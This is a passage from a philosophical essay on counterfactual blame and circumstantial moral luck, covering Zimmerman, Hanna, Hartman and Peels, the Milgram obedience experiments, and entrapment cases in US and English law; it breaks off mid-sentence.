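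### Jimmy and the closed restaurant

Hanna begins with the simplest rule, G, which in slightly different words is:

- G: If a person would freely do something in certain circumstances, she is as responsible as she would have been if she had freely done it in those circumstances.

It makes more sense to read G as adding an entry to a person's moral record for each act than to take it literally. Taken literally, G gives most people several degrees of responsibility at once, since they would behave badly in some situations and well in others.

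Jimmy has promised his spouse to stop eating at the local McDonald's. He knows that if he drove past while it was open, he would give in, so he makes sure never to drive past then. Under G, he is as blameworthy as if he had broken his promise. Hanna thinks that Jimmy isn't to blame at all for what he would do if he drove past. Perhaps his weakness for hamburgers counts against him a little, but the fact that he would break his promise adds nothing to that. This seems right, because someone who knows his weakness and plans around it is doing what a person who takes promises seriously should do.

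Defenders of the counterfactual view could try to exempt Jimmy by restricting the rule to situations that a person can't control:

- G∗: If a person would freely do something in certain circumstances, and she has no control over whether she is in them, she is as responsible as she would have been if she had freely done it in those circumstances.

The dissertation *Moral Luck* (Beach, 2012) examines a principle Zimmerman proposed in 1987 that includes a condition like this. The condition clears Jimmy as long as he can choose his route. But suppose the McDonald's closes down. Jimmy can no longer control whether he drives past it while it is open, because he can't do so at all, yet it is still true that he would give in if he did. G∗ therefore makes him as blameworthy as a promise-breaker from the day the restaurant shuts, which is absurd. It also makes his blameworthiness depend on somebody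 else's business decision, when the view was meant to remove that sort of luck.

Hanna's other objection concerns a man exactly like Jimmy, except that roadworks force him to drive past the open restaurant. He goes in and breaks his promise. The two men differ only because of the roadworks, so the comparative control principle requires us to blame them equally. G∗ can't explain why, because Jimmy still controls his route. Only G gives that result, so anyone who wants to keep the comparative principle has to accept G and its implausible verdict on Jimmy.

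A defender could accept G but soften the verdict by adding counterfactuals. Jimmy would avoid the restaurant and keep his promise if he could, but he would break it if he couldn't avoid the restaurant. Judged on both, he might be only as bad as someone who breaks a promise on the spur of the moment. Hanna answers with a case about praise. Suppose Jimmy is a racist who would help a suffering person of another race if he met one, because his sympathy would overcome his prejudice. He hates this about himself and avoids such people to make sure he never helps one. On this proposal, he gets credit for the help he would have given, but Hanna thinks he deserves none. Hanna's verdict is less clear here than in the original case, since some people will think Jimmy's sympathy counts slightly in his favour, but it would be strange to praise him as if he had helped someone.

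### Jenny's utopia

Hanna also asks what would make someone like Jimmy culpable. People who deserve blame for an act usually had strong reasons against it and didn't respond to them well enough. If a counterfactual can make someone blameworthy, either it is enough that she *would* respond badly to reasons in some other situation, or she is responding badly to reasons *now* by letting herself remain someone who would.

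Jimmy is a problem for the first explanation, because he responds well to his reasons by staying away. The second fits him better, because he might forget and end up outside the restaurant, which gives him some reason to work on his self-control. But it doesn't fit Jenny, who lives in a peaceful and isolated utopia. Nobody there has ever had to resist a tyrant, so she hasn't developed the traits that would help her do so. She would collaborate in conditions like those of Nazi Germany. Hanna denies that Jenny is as culpable as a collaborator, because those conditions are too remote to give her strong reasons to prepare for them.

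The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a clash of intuitions, since Zimmerman would presumably judge Jenny as harshly as someone who did collaborate. But Hanna's argument has more than intuition behind it, because anyone who blames Jenny should be able to say what she ought to have done differently, and it is hard to think of anything.

### Unlike acts, and too many of them

Hartman argues that the problem is much more general. A *possible world* is a complete way things might have been, and the more it resembles the actual world, the closer it is. Sandra is a mild-mannered woman who would freely organise the deaths of hundreds of thousands of people in some distant possible world. Job is a janitor who would become a chemist and cure cancer in another. On Zimmerman's view, Sandra is as blameworthy as someone who has committed genocide, and Job is as praiseworthy as someone who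 has cured cancer, even though neither has ever done anything remotely like these acts.

The number of unperformed acts is also a problem. There seems to be no limit to the situations a person could have been in, so she may be blameworthy in virtue of infinitely many acts and praiseworthy in virtue of infinitely many others. Zimmerman says that his view "opens up the floodgates". Hartman infers that everyone would be infinitely blameworthy and infinitely praiseworthy, assuming that praise and blame don't cancel out. This inference is a little hasty, because many of the situations are near duplicates, such as offers of £5,000 and £5,001, and a sensible moral record would not count both. But even if we group similar situations together, a vast number of different ones remains.

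A related worry is that what people actually do would hardly matter. Resisting a real temptation today would improve only one entry in an enormous record of actual and possible acts. A person would then have little reason to behave well for the sake of what she deserves, though she could still do so for the sake of other people. It could also become hard to compare people. Because Zimmerman lets a person's traits vary as well as her circumstances, it is hard to think of a crime she would not have committed in some version of her life. A collaborator and a resistance fighter might then have much the same record.

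Hartman finally tries to derive a contradiction from the counterfactual view, using Charles, the moderate gambler who would bet away his savings if he lost his job. Suppose his wife, Jan, knows this and resents him for it. She is in an ideal position to blame him, since she knows the facts, isn't a hypocrite, is close to him and would have lost her own money. Hartman adopts Angela Smith's account of blame as moral protest, on which blaming someone means protesting the implicit claim in their action that it is acceptable to act that way. But Charles thinks it would be terribly wrong to gamble away his family's savings, and he has never done it or intended to, so Jan has nothing to protest. If even she can't meaningfully blame him, Hartman argues, he isn't blameworthy, yet the view implies that he is.

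This is a contradiction only for someone who accepts the protest theory. If blame is an entry in a moral ledger, as Zimmerman thinks, Jan can blame Charles without protesting against anything. Zimmerman might add that people can be blameworthy even when blaming them achieves nothing, such as criminals who died centuries ago. Hartman can reply that a dead criminal at least did something to object to. But that reply doesn't show that the counterfactual view contradicts itself.

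### Peels and situations that could easily have arisen

The obvious remedy is to count only what a person would have done in situations that could easily have arisen. Peels defends a restriction of this kind in *A Modal Solution to the Problem of Moral Luck*. He worries that he might be as blameworthy as a fifteenth-century Aztec priest who sacrificed a peasant, simply because he would have done the same had he been one. He also rejects Zimmerman's idea that a person can be blameworthy without being blameworthy for anything, and holds instead that people are blameworthy for being such that they would freely do certain things.

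Peels bases the restriction on a definition of luck. An event is lucky or unlucky for a person if and only if:

1. she has no control over whether it occurs,
2. it is significant to her, and
3. it occurs in the actual world but fails to occur in a wide range of close possible worlds.

The third condition separates Peels from Zimmerman, for whom lack of control is enough for luck. Someone who finds his car where he parked it that morning isn't normally lucky, because cars seldom disappear. He would be lucky if ten thieves had set out to steal it and accidents had stopped them all. Peels imagines that Fred meant to join two friends who were recklessly shooting at targets in a garden where children were playing, but his car broke down on the way. Fred could easily have been there, so it counts against him that he would have been just as reckless. Peels could not easily have been an Aztec priest,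 so what he would have done as one doesn't count against him. Sandra and Jenny escape blame for the same reason.

Hartman replies that people could easily have done things utterly unlike anything they have done. In his example, Ben is neither very good nor very bad. His parents miss a flight that they catch in most close possible worlds. In those worlds, the plane crashes because of the maintenance crew's mistakes, and Ben, maddened by grief, kills several airline employees. Peels's restriction doesn't rule out blaming the actual Ben, who has never hurt anyone, for these murders.

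Kosterec (2024), in *On the Modal Solution to the Problem of Moral Luck*, answers that Ben's case falls outside Peels's definition, which requires an unlucky event to occur in the actual world and be absent from most close ones. The crash happens in most close worlds but not in the actual one. Kosterec is right about the crash, but it doesn't follow that Ben isn't lucky. His parents missed the flight in the actual world but not in most close ones. Ben didn't control that event, and it matters enormously to him, so it meets all three conditions. Hartman describes the luck in much this way in a footnote. Kosterec doesn't accept Peels's solution either, and ends with his own counterexample.

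A further difficulty about control arises if two equally corrupt judges have never been offered a bribe, but one works in a city where bribery is common and the other in a town where it is almost unknown. Under Peels's restriction, only the city judge is to blame for being willing to take a bribe, because only she could easily have met a briber. If a ministry assigned the judges to their posts, this difference in blame depends entirely on something neither of them controlled. Peels can say that the town judge isn't *lucky* in his sense, but the comparative control principle is about control, and this difference violates it just as the difference between Thomson's judges does.

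Peels's view also gives some actual choices an implausible importance. What a person would do presumably depends on her character, which her acts help to form. Hartman points out that one lie could then change how she would behave in a huge number of nearby situations, and so make her staggeringly blameworthy.

### Whether there is any fact about what she would have done

All these rules assume that there are facts about what people would freely have done. Libertarians about free will, who think that people act freely and that free acts are not causally determined, have reason to doubt this. Suppose that if someone offered Judge Counterfactual a bribe, her character and situation would not determine whether she took it. Then it is hard to see what could make it true now that she *would* take it.

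Philosophers call this the *grounding objection*, and Hartman considers three possible grounds. The agent's actual choices can't be the ground, because she has made none about a bribe. Her character can't be the ground if it leaves the choice open. God's will can't be the ground either, because if God settled what she would choose, the choice would no longer come from her. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga replies that he is more confident that there are truths about what people would freely do than that every such truth needs a ground.

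Another argument uses David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals. On this theory, "if she were offered a bribe, she would take it" is true only if she takes it in *all* the closest worlds in which someone offers her one. If her choice is undetermined, some of these worlds match the actual world's laws and history exactly up to the moment of choice, and she takes the bribe in some of those and refuses it in others. So it is false both that she would take it and that she would refuse it.

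Beach makes a similar point by imagining that we could rewind and replay a choice. A free agent would sometimes choose differently. A very hungry woman offered either a plate of waffles or a plate of live insects would take the waffles every time, and Beach concludes that the insects were never a real option for her. This conclusion is hard to accept in moral cases. A thoroughly honest judge might refuse a bribe on every replay, and most people would say she refused it freely.

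Compatibilists can agree with them, because they think an act can be free even if earlier events determined it. They also have no difficulty with the counterfactuals, since in a deterministic world the full circumstances determine what the person would do. But if the past and the laws of nature determined that George would shoot, his act depended on factors he didn't control. Hartman argues that someone who lets this much luck affect blame has no good reason to exclude the luck of a passing truck. A libertarian who insists that luck is irrelevant, and who finds that the counterfactuals are never true, is in a worse position, because she can't raise the lucky person's blame to match the unlucky person's and so has to reduce everyone's blame to almost nothing.

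Luck in circumstances would remain even if there were no facts about what people would do in situations they never face. Hanna points out that there may be no fact about whether a certain man would save a drowning baby. But if he came across one, he would either save it and deserve praise or let it die and deserve blame, so it is luck that he never has to do one or the other.

### A 99% chance of murder

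Zimmerman has a reply for those who doubt the counterfactuals. Perhaps it is never strictly true that Georg would have killed his target if the truck hadn't been in the way, but it may be true that he had a 99% probability of doing so. Zimmerman thinks that one of two things then follows:

- there is a 99% chance that Georg is as responsible as George, or
- Georg is 99% as responsible as George.

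He leans towards the first and, as Beach reports, supports it with an analogy. Suppose one heap of white powder is sugar, and another has a 99% chance of being sugar and a 1% chance of being salt. The second heap is 99% likely to be as sweet as the first, rather than 99% as sweet.

Hanna objects that the word "probably" can go in two places:

- Probably, Georg would have killed his target.
- Georg would probably have killed his target.

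The first sentence means that a certain counterfactual is likely to be true. But if there are no true counterfactuals about undetermined choices, the probability that this one is true is zero. The analogy with the powder has the same weakness. The second heap is already either sugar or salt, even if nobody knows which, but if Georg's choice is undetermined, there is no such hidden fact about what he would choose.

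The second sentence avoids that problem because it describes only how strongly Georg was inclined to shoot, but neither of Zimmerman's conclusions follows from it. Even with a clear view, Georg might have lowered his gun, so the truck isn't the only difference between him and George. George also made a choice that Georg might not have made. Hanna says it follows only that Georg would probably have been as responsible as George, which is compatible with Georg having been lucky.

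Hanna supports this with a variation. Suppose the truck moves on, Georg gets a clear shot, and he decides not to fire. It is still true that someone in his position would probably have fired. If that were enough to make him 99% as responsible as a murderer, he would still be that responsible after sparing his victim, which can't be right. A defender might say that the rule applies only until the person has made his choice. But then Georg was 99% as culpable as a murderer a moment before and removed nearly all of that blame by lowering the gun. The result is even odder when the probability is low. A man with a 10% chance of shooting would bear a tenth of a murderer's blame until he decided not to shoot, even though that was always the likely outcome.

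Beach proposes using the probabilities differently, by making a person's blame proportional to how likely he was to commit the wrong. He compares degrees of cruelty to glasses of salted water, one of which can be less salty than another even though both clearly contain salt. This comparison suits a trait that people have to different degrees better than the powder does. But the saltiness corresponds to how cruel someone is now, which could explain a difference in blame without any appeal to acts he never performed. Proportional blame would not eliminate luck either. George would be fully responsible and Georg only 99% responsible, and as Hartman notes, the remaining 1% still depends on which circumstances were actual.

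### Revealing a disposition and creating one

Peels's restriction depends on how far a situation is from the actual world. It may be better to ask whether the act would come from the person's actual character. Some circumstances would reveal a disposition she already has, while others would create a new one. Hartman similarly distinguishes acts a person would perform with her actual character from acts she would perform with a different one. To apply this distinction, we imagine the person as she is now and change only what happens to her.

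| Person | What the person would do | What the circumstances would do |
|---|---|---|
| Georg, behind the truck | Shoot his target | Reveal a plan he already has |
| The indifferent judge | Take a bribe | Reveal how little she cares about fairness |
| Jimmy | Break his promise | Reveal a weakness he already guards against |
| Jenny | Collaborate | Reveal a lack of resistance, but create the motive |
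| The brittle judge | Take a very large bribe | Create most of the greed |
| Charles | Gamble away his savings | Create the despair that drives him to it |
| Ben | Kill airline staff | Create the desire for revenge |
| Scarred Childhood | Drive home drunk | Create a different woman |

This handles Ben better than Peels's restriction does. He would commit the murders in possible worlds close to the actual one, but out of a hatred he has never felt. Jenny would collaborate only in remote possible worlds, but doing so would partly reveal what she is like now, since she already lacks the strength to resist a tyrant. This lack is a gap in her character rather than a vice, and Hanna has a better explanation of why she isn't to blame, which is that she has had no reason to develop that strength.

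The emigrant's case depends on details that the story leaves out. If he was already cruel when he left in 1929, life under the Nazis would only have let him act on his cruelty. If he was an ordinary, rather obedient man, years of propaganda and promotion might have made him cruel. Kosterec describes a clearer example, in which a boy called Herman moves with his family from Germany to Australia in the early 1930s and becomes a polite and caring young man. Had they stayed, he might have become an SS officer full of hatred, but the young man in Australia has no hidden hatred that those circumstances would have revealed.

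Jimmy's case shows that revealing a disposition isn't enough for blame. An open restaurant would reveal a real weakness in him, but because of what he does about that weakness, he still doesn't deserve the blame due to someone who breaks a promise. The distinction can rule out some counterfactuals, but it can't establish that any of the others count against a person.

An infant who dies has almost no character for circumstances to reveal, and theologians argued about this case long before the modern debate. Around 428, Augustine, the bishop of Hippo, wrote *On the Predestination of the Saints* in response to monks in southern Gaul. All sides accepted that baptised infants who died were saved and that unbaptised ones were not. Some of the monks suggested that God decided which infants received baptism by foreseeing how each would have lived. Augustine rejected this, citing St Paul's statement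 that people will be judged by what they have done in the body. He denied that this could include what they would have done if they had lived longer. He also cited a passage in the Book of Wisdom about a good man whom God takes away early so that wickedness will not corrupt him. If God judged people for sins they would have committed, an early death would not help this man.

The argument about the good man applies to adults with settled characters as well as to infants. It assumes that a person who dies before being tempted escapes guilt, which Zimmerman denies. Augustine still thought that unbaptised infants were justly condemned for original sin, the guilt that everyone inherits from Adam, and they had no more control over that than over how they would have lived.

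Counting only the acts that would reveal a person's existing character also partly solves the problem about truth. The philosopher Robert Kane holds that an act can be free even when a person's character determines it, as long as she formed that character through earlier undetermined choices. A judge who freely made herself corrupt might be certain to take a bribe if offered one, and her character would make that counterfactual true. Zimmerman can't use this idea, because he denies that people are responsible for their characters, but Hartman thinks that Peels, Enoch and Marmor could.

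If only actual character counts, a great deal of luck remains. The Australian Herman escapes the SS officer's blame only because his parents emigrated. The timid man who walks away from an insult is lucky that his upbringing didn't make him hot-tempered. Even people who form their characters through free choices depend on circumstances for the choices they get. This luck violates the comparative control principle, which was the main reason for counting unperformed acts.

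Without that principle, it is unclear what the counterfactuals add. We can blame Georg for his plan and the indifferent judge for how little she cares about justice, and what they would have done is only evidence of that plan or attitude. People like Charles and the brittle judge have no such plan or attitude, so the counterfactual itself would have to be a ground for blaming them, and they are among the hardest people to blame.

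## Obedience experiments and police stings as tests of disposition

Claims about what someone would have done are usually guesses, but psychologists and police officers can sometimes test them by creating the circumstances and watching what the person does. In Operation Greylord, which began in Chicago around 1980, the FBI did to real judges what the briber does in Thomson's story. Agents staged criminal cases, and an undercover lawyer, Terrence Hake, offered money to fix them. Prosecutors eventually charged 17 judges.

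A judge who takes the FBI's money is no longer in Judge Counterfactual's position, because she has now taken a bribe and people can blame her for that. The sting therefore can't settle what she deserved beforehand. It can only give evidence of what she was already like, provided it didn't make her that way, and of what similar people would do if tested.

### Milgram's procedure

*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes the most famous test of this sort, an experiment at Yale with 40 men aged between 20 and 50 who thought they had volunteered for a study of memory. Each man met a mild-mannered accountant who posed as a second volunteer. They drew lots for the roles of teacher and learner, but both slips said "Teacher", and the accountant always claimed to have drawn "Learner". The experimenter then strapped the accountant into a chair in the next room and attached an electrode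 to his wrist.

The teacher sat at a machine with 30 switches, running from 15 volts to 450 in steps of 15. He felt one real shock of 45 volts, but the machine gave no others. His job was to read out word pairs, test the learner's memory of them and give a shock for each wrong answer, moving up one switch every time. Following a script, the learner got about three answers in four wrong. At 300 volts he pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts and then fell silent. The experimenter told the teacher to count silence as a wrong answer.

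If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter gave up to four prods in a fixed order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on". If the teacher still refused after the fourth, the experimenter ended the session. He had no power to punish anyone, and the men had already been told they could keep their $4.50 whatever happened.

Milgram had asked 14 psychology students to predict the result, and on average they expected about 1% of people to reach 450 volts. Of the 40 men, 26 did, and nobody stopped before 300 volts. Many sweated, trembled or dug their fingernails into their flesh as they went on.

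### How the situation changed the result

Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, pooled the 21 in which obeying meant going up to the maximum shock, and found that 43.6% of 740 people did so. The rate varied very widely between versions.

| Version | Reached 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner pounds on the wall but never speaks | 26 of 40 |
| Learner cries out from the next room | 25 of 40 |
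| Learner sits in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Teacher holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Someone else gives the shocks while the teacher reads the words | 37 of 40 |
| Two other teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves the room | 9 of 40 |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Teacher chooses the level of the shocks | 1 of 40 |

Each person took part only once, but these figures still imply something about individuals. If the groups were alike, about 93% of people would go along while someone else gave the shocks and about 3% would choose 450 volts themselves, so at least 90% would do the first but not the second. Likewise, at least half would obey when alone with the experimenter but not after seeing two colleagues refuse. The groups were small, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but most people's obedience must depend on the situation.

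Ethical rules now prevent psychologists from repeating Milgram's full procedure, so Jerry Burger, an American psychologist, repeated part of it in *Replicating Milgram* (2009). He stopped at 150 volts, when the learner first demands to be let out, because 26 of the 33 people who went past that point in the comparable version of Milgram's experiment continued to the end. Burger screened out volunteers who might react badly and told the rest three times that they could leave and keep their $50. Of 40 people, 28 (70%) were ready to go past 150 volts, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's version. Another 30 people first saw a fellow teacher refuse, and 19 of them were still ready to continue. Burger's results suggest that people haven't become much more defiant since the 1960s, though nobody can know how many of the 28 would have stopped later.

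### What the participants believed

A subject who thinks the shocks are fake hasn't shown that he would torture anyone. Milgram said that, with few exceptions, his subjects believed the shocks were real, and the first group rated the pain of the last shocks at an average of 13.42 on a 14-point scale. His later survey supported this less clearly. In *Obedience to Authority* (1974), he reported that 56% of those who replied said they had fully believed the learner was getting painful shocks, while another 24% had some doubts but thought he probably was.

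Using an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata, Gina Perry and three colleagues report in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram’s Obedience Experiments* that in 18 of the 23 versions of the experiment, people who fully believed in the shocks gave weaker ones on average than people who didn't. An earlier study used recordings of 91 conversations held straight after the sessions. According to PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019), most of the obedient subjects in those recordings said they continued because they thought the learner was not really being harmed.

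Doris, Niemi and Machery (2024) argue in *True believers* that disbelief can't be the general explanation, because it fits poorly with how people behaved in the experiments and what they said about them. It is hard to see why a man would tremble over a shock he thought was imaginary. People who have just obeyed also have an obvious motive to say they were never fooled, yet 48% of the obedient subjects in Milgram's survey said they had fully believed the shocks were real.

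Doubt doesn't excuse everyone else either. A man who thinks there is an even chance that someone next door is in agony, and carries on for the sake of a memory test, is taking a terrible risk. Under criminal law, he would be considered reckless. The evidence about disbelief lowers the estimate of how many people would knowingly torture a stranger on request, but a large number would still at least risk it.

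Researchers also dispute what the obedient subjects were disposed to do. *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the “obedience experiments” were not really dangerous* (Jarrett, 2017) described the leading theory at the time as "engaged followership", which holds that people do bad things because they see them as serving a good cause, in this case science. Recent work by David Kaposi and David Sumeghy makes this harder to accept. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram’s obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) reports that they listened to 136 recorded sessions and checked whether teachers followed the five steps required for each shock. No obedient subject did so throughout. On average, obedient subjects broke the rules in 48.4% of their shock sequences, most often by reading the next question while the learner was screaming and couldn't have heard it. Those who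 eventually refused had broken the rules in 30.6% of theirs. People who cared mainly about the science should have followed the procedure more carefully, though the tapes can't show whether the rule-breakers were indifferent or panicking.

### Situationism and luck

Milgram's variations became a standard argument for *situationism*, the view that differences in situation explain much more of people's behaviour than differences in character do. The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris used it against the idea that people have traits, such as honesty and compassion, that show in every kind of situation. Schlee (2024), in *Responsibility for Character Traits*, calls these global traits. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal, and found that a child's honesty in one test predicted little about their honesty in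 the next. In a 1973 experiment by John Darley and Daniel Batson, seminary students passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of those who thought they had time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those in a great hurry.

Situationism leaves room for dispositions. Lawfare's *The Psychology of a New Obedience Paradigm* notes that the situation alone can't explain why some people refused while others in it obeyed. Fourteen of Milgram's first 40 men stopped, and something about them must have differed from the other 26. The experiments do cast doubt on the belief that this difference is a broad trait. Burger measured how much his volunteers tended to sympathise with others, and found that the more sympathetic ones voiced reluctance earlier but were no more likely to stop.

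This is a problem for the Character View, on which people are to blame for their traits alone. If most traits are narrow, a person has many of them, and we learn little about any one of them by calling her cruel or kind. The counterfactual view needs only facts about what she would do, not broad traits. But Milgram's results make its implications more extreme. Someone in New Haven who never saw the advertisement had, on the face of it, nearly a two-in-three chance of being a person who would have gone to 450 volts in the first version of the experiment. On Zimmerman's view, if he would have done so freely, he is as blameworthy as the men who did.

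The obedience experiments also provide an unusually clear case of luck in circumstances, because volunteers had no say in which version they entered. In one version, 37 of 40 men helped to give shocks up to the maximum level, while in another, where the men chose the level themselves, only one of 40 went that high. If the groups were alike, the comparative control principle requires us to judge them equally blameworthy overall. Yet it seems wrong to blame the men who spared the learner the strongest shocks for what they would have done had they volunteered in a different month.

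Marcela Herdova and Stephen Kearns examine this kind of luck in *Get Lucky* (2015). They take situationism to be roughly the claim that morally irrelevant features of our surroundings greatly influence what we do without our noticing. Which of these features we meet is often a matter of luck, so whether we end up blameworthy seems to be a matter of luck too. They regard this as a distinct type of circumstantial luck, and perhaps a more worrying one than the familiar examples. Nagel's collaborator at least knew he lived under the Nazis and could ask himself whether to resist them, whereas a student who walks past a sick man because he is late may never realise that this is why he didn't stop.

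Milgram's experiment fits this description only in part. His subjects knew that a scientist was giving them orders, and many of them argued with him. But they may not have realized how much it mattered that he was in the room, or that each shock was only 15 volts stronger than the one before. That ignorance might reduce their blame for giving in but can't remove it, since they could hear the learner's protests and knew that those were a reason to stop.

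### A disposition that most people share

If most people would obey, that could count in favor of a man who obeyed or against everyone else. Some of Milgram's readers say that such a man did only what anybody would have done, and others say that ordinary people are much worse than they think they are.

The first conclusion is right when a high rate of failure shows that the right act was very hard. Courts already reason a little like this about duress. The Model Penal Code excuses someone who gives in to threats that "a person of reasonable firmness in his situation would have been unable to resist". But a high rate of failure doesn't always mean difficulty. Nearly everyone exaggerates on a CV now and then because they don't try to be honest, and hardly any of them would find honesty too hard. The men who trembled in Milgram's experiment do seem to have found it hard to stop, and that is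 a better reason for leniency than how many of them obeyed, although refusing would have led to nothing worse than an awkward conversation.

How widespread a disposition is also depends on what the testers ask people to do. The neuroscientist Emilie Caspar orders volunteers to give one another real but tolerable shocks. She reports in *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* that only 27 of about 800 disobeyed, 21 of them for the sake of other people. This is far more obedience than Milgram found, but a volunteer who gives a brief shock to another consenting volunteer has done little that deserves blame. Readiness to follow instructions is mostly a useful trait. Milgram ended his article by describing a conflict between two deeply ingrained dispositions, the first to avoid harming people and the second to obey legitimate authorities. The obedient men were at fault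 because of the circumstances in which they let the second override the first.

The obedience rates can't support the counterfactual view, because blaming everyone who would have obeyed already assumes that view is true. The rates matter more to who is entitled to blame others. A woman who would probably have gone to 450 volts is in a poor position to look down on a man who did. He may still deserve blame, just as a thief does when his accuser is also a thief.

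### Two tests of entrapment

Milgram explained the deception to his subjects, introduced them to the unharmed learner and sent them home. A police sting can send its target to prison, so courts have had to decide when a test is fair enough to support a conviction. *Entrapment* happens, roughly, when officers or their agents get someone to commit a crime in order to prosecute him. It is a complete defence in the United States, where courts define it in two ways.

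Federal courts and most states use the *subjective test* for entrapment, under which prosecutors must show that the defendant was predisposed to commit the crime if the government induced it. In *Sherman v. United States* (1958), an informer met Sherman at a doctor's surgery where both men were being treated for addiction. The informer said he was suffering and asked repeatedly for drugs, until Sherman gave way and supplied some. Chief Justice Warren wrote that courts must distinguish "the trap for the unwary innocent and the trap for the unwary criminal". Sherman had two old drug convictions, but the Supreme Court held that these didn't show he was ready to sell drugs while he was trying to give them up.

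Under the *objective test*, entrapment depends on what the police did, and the defendant's own disposition is irrelevant. The Model Penal Code says that officers entrap someone if their methods create a substantial risk that people who are not ready to commit the offence will commit it. In California, the question is whether the pressure was likely to induce a normally law-abiding person to offend. A career drug dealer can therefore go free if the police put too much pressure on him.

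Only the subjective test is meant to establish what the defendant was like. This is somewhat unfair, because prosecutors may bring up his past to prove predisposition, and the police can safely put more pressure on a man with a record than on a man without one. The objective test treats everyone alike, but courts using it have to assume a level of temptation that a normal person would resist. Such assumptions can be wrong, as when Milgram's students underestimated how many people would obey orders to give electric shocks.

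### Jacobson's twenty-six months

In February 1984, Keith Jacobson, a Nebraska farmer, legally ordered two magazines from a California bookshop. They contained photographs of naked boys, although he said he had expected young men of at least 18. Congress made such purchases a crime a few months later. Postal inspectors found his name on the shop's mailing list, and in January 1985 they began writing to him.

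Over the next 26 months, two government agencies contacted him through five invented organisations and a fictitious pen pal. Some letters asked about his sexual interests. Others were supposedly from campaigners against censorship, who said they funded their lobbying through catalogue sales. In 1987 both agencies offered him illegal material, and he ordered some each time. Officers delivered a magazine and then arrested him. When they searched his house, they found the two magazines he had bought legally and the material the government had sent him, but nothing else to suggest that he collected child pornography.

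The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in *Jacobson v. United States* (1992) by five votes to four. Justice White held that prosecutors had to prove that Jacobson was already disposed to break the law when the government first approached him. His earlier purchase didn't prove this, because the purchase was legal and most people obey laws they dislike. His replies to the letters showed certain interests but not a willingness to commit a crime to satisfy them. The letters had also presented buying such material as part of a fight for freedom. White wrote that agents may not "implant in an innocent person's mind the disposition to commit a criminal act".

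Justice O'Connor, dissenting, pointed out that Jacobson had accepted both offers to buy that he received. She thought a jury could reasonably conclude that he had been willing all along, and that nothing in the letters amounted to coercion. The evidence does leave that possibility open, but the rule about timing is sound. Anyone who commits a crime is willing to commit it at that moment, so if prosecutors could rely on a defendant's state of mind at the time of the crime, everyone who gave in to a sting would count as predisposed. Jacobson may have had no disposition to buy until the sting gave him one, just as Martin's wire was dead until the device made it live.

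In *United States v. Hollingsworth* (1994), a federal appeals court took the idea further. An orthodontist and a farmer had bought licences for foreign banks but had no customers. An undercover agent answered their advertisement and drew them into money laundering. Judge Richard Posner held that a predisposed person must be both willing to commit the crime and in a position to commit it without the government's help. These two had no criminal contacts and would probably have given up banking. Not all other federal courts have accepted this test, but it makes sense if the aim of stings is to catch people who would otherwise offend. It is a much weaker measure of blame, because it can clear one of two equally willing men only because he lacks criminal contacts. It would clear Judge Counterfactual only if nobody ever offered bribes where her court sat.

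### Looseley and the English approach

English law gives less weight to predisposition. Entrapment is not a defence there, but a court can halt a prosecution as an abuse of its process. The House of Lords explained when courts should do so in *R v Looseley* (2001).

In the first case, an undercover officer was investigating heroin dealing around a pub in Guildford. Someone there gave him Looseley's name and number. The officer rang and asked for heroin, and Looseley readily agreed and supplied it. In the second, officers offered a man cheap cigarettes and repeatedly asked him for heroin. He told them he wasn't really into heroin, but eventually got them some as a favour in return. The Lords upheld Looseley's conviction and decided the judge had been right to stop the other man's trial.

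Lord Nicholls suggested asking whether the police did no more than give the defendant "an unexceptional opportunity to commit a crime". If they behaved as an ordinary customer would, they haven't caused the crime in an objectionable way. What counts as ordinary varies with the offence. Drug buyers, for example, commonly have to ask more than once. Officers should normally also have reasonable grounds to suspect the person, or to suspect crime in a particular place. A criminal record isn't enough by itself, and a defendant's predisposition doesn't make bad police conduct acceptable.

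The English test is about the police, but it may also give better evidence of a defendant's disposition than his record does. Looseley's quick agreement to a routine request suggests he would have sold heroin to the next caller too. The second man's reluctance suggests he supplied the drug because of the cigarettes and the officers' persistence. A judge could not learn either of these things from past convictions alone.

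### Whether entrapment reduces blame

It is hard to explain why courts free the entrapped by saying they are less to blame, because the defence does not cover people tempted by private individuals. If an acquaintance who really was an addict had begged Sherman for drugs in the same words, Sherman would have had no defence of entrapment. Yet if the pressure made him less blameworthy, it should do so whoever applied it. Yaffe calls this the problem of private entrapment.

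One solution is to separate the strength of the temptation from its source. Begging, false friendship and very large sums of money can all reduce blame, and they do so equally whether the police or an ordinary criminal uses them. Police involvement raises a separate objection to the prosecution. Duff argues that a state can lose its standing to call someone to account for a crime it helped to bring about. In a 1985 essay, Gerald Dworkin objected that officers who invite people to break the law are working against the law's purpose, which is that people should keep it.

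Daniel Hill, Stephen McLeod and Attila Tanyi have given this dispute a more careful footing. In *The Concept of Entrapment* (2018), they propose that a law-enforcement agent entraps a target when the following hold:

- the agent plans that the target should commit a crime,
- the agent procures it, by soliciting, persuading or inciting the target,
- the agent intends that it should be possible to trace the crime to the target, and
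- the agent intends that someone should then be able to prosecute the target, or threaten to.

They deliberately leave open whether the agent acts wrongly and how culpable the target is. This seems the right starting point, since neither follows from the definition of entrapment. An undercover officer who asks a busy contract killer to carry out a murder meets the definition, and the killer is no less wicked because his client is a police officer. In a later article on the charge of incoherence, they argue that the best form of the charge is that officers pursue contrary ends at once. They think even this version covers every case of entrapment only if officers have an absolute duty never to create crimes.

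So an entrapped person can be less blameworthy, wrongly prosecuted, both or neither. Sherman was probably both. The career dealer who wins under the objective test is wrongly prosecuted but fully to blame. A bank clerk who steals because a real lover threatens to leave her may be less to blame than most thieves, but the prosecutor does nothing wrong by charging her.

### When a test reveals a disposition

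Both the experiments and the stings raise the earlier question of whether circumstances reveal a disposition or create one. A test is good evidence that a person already had a disposition when:

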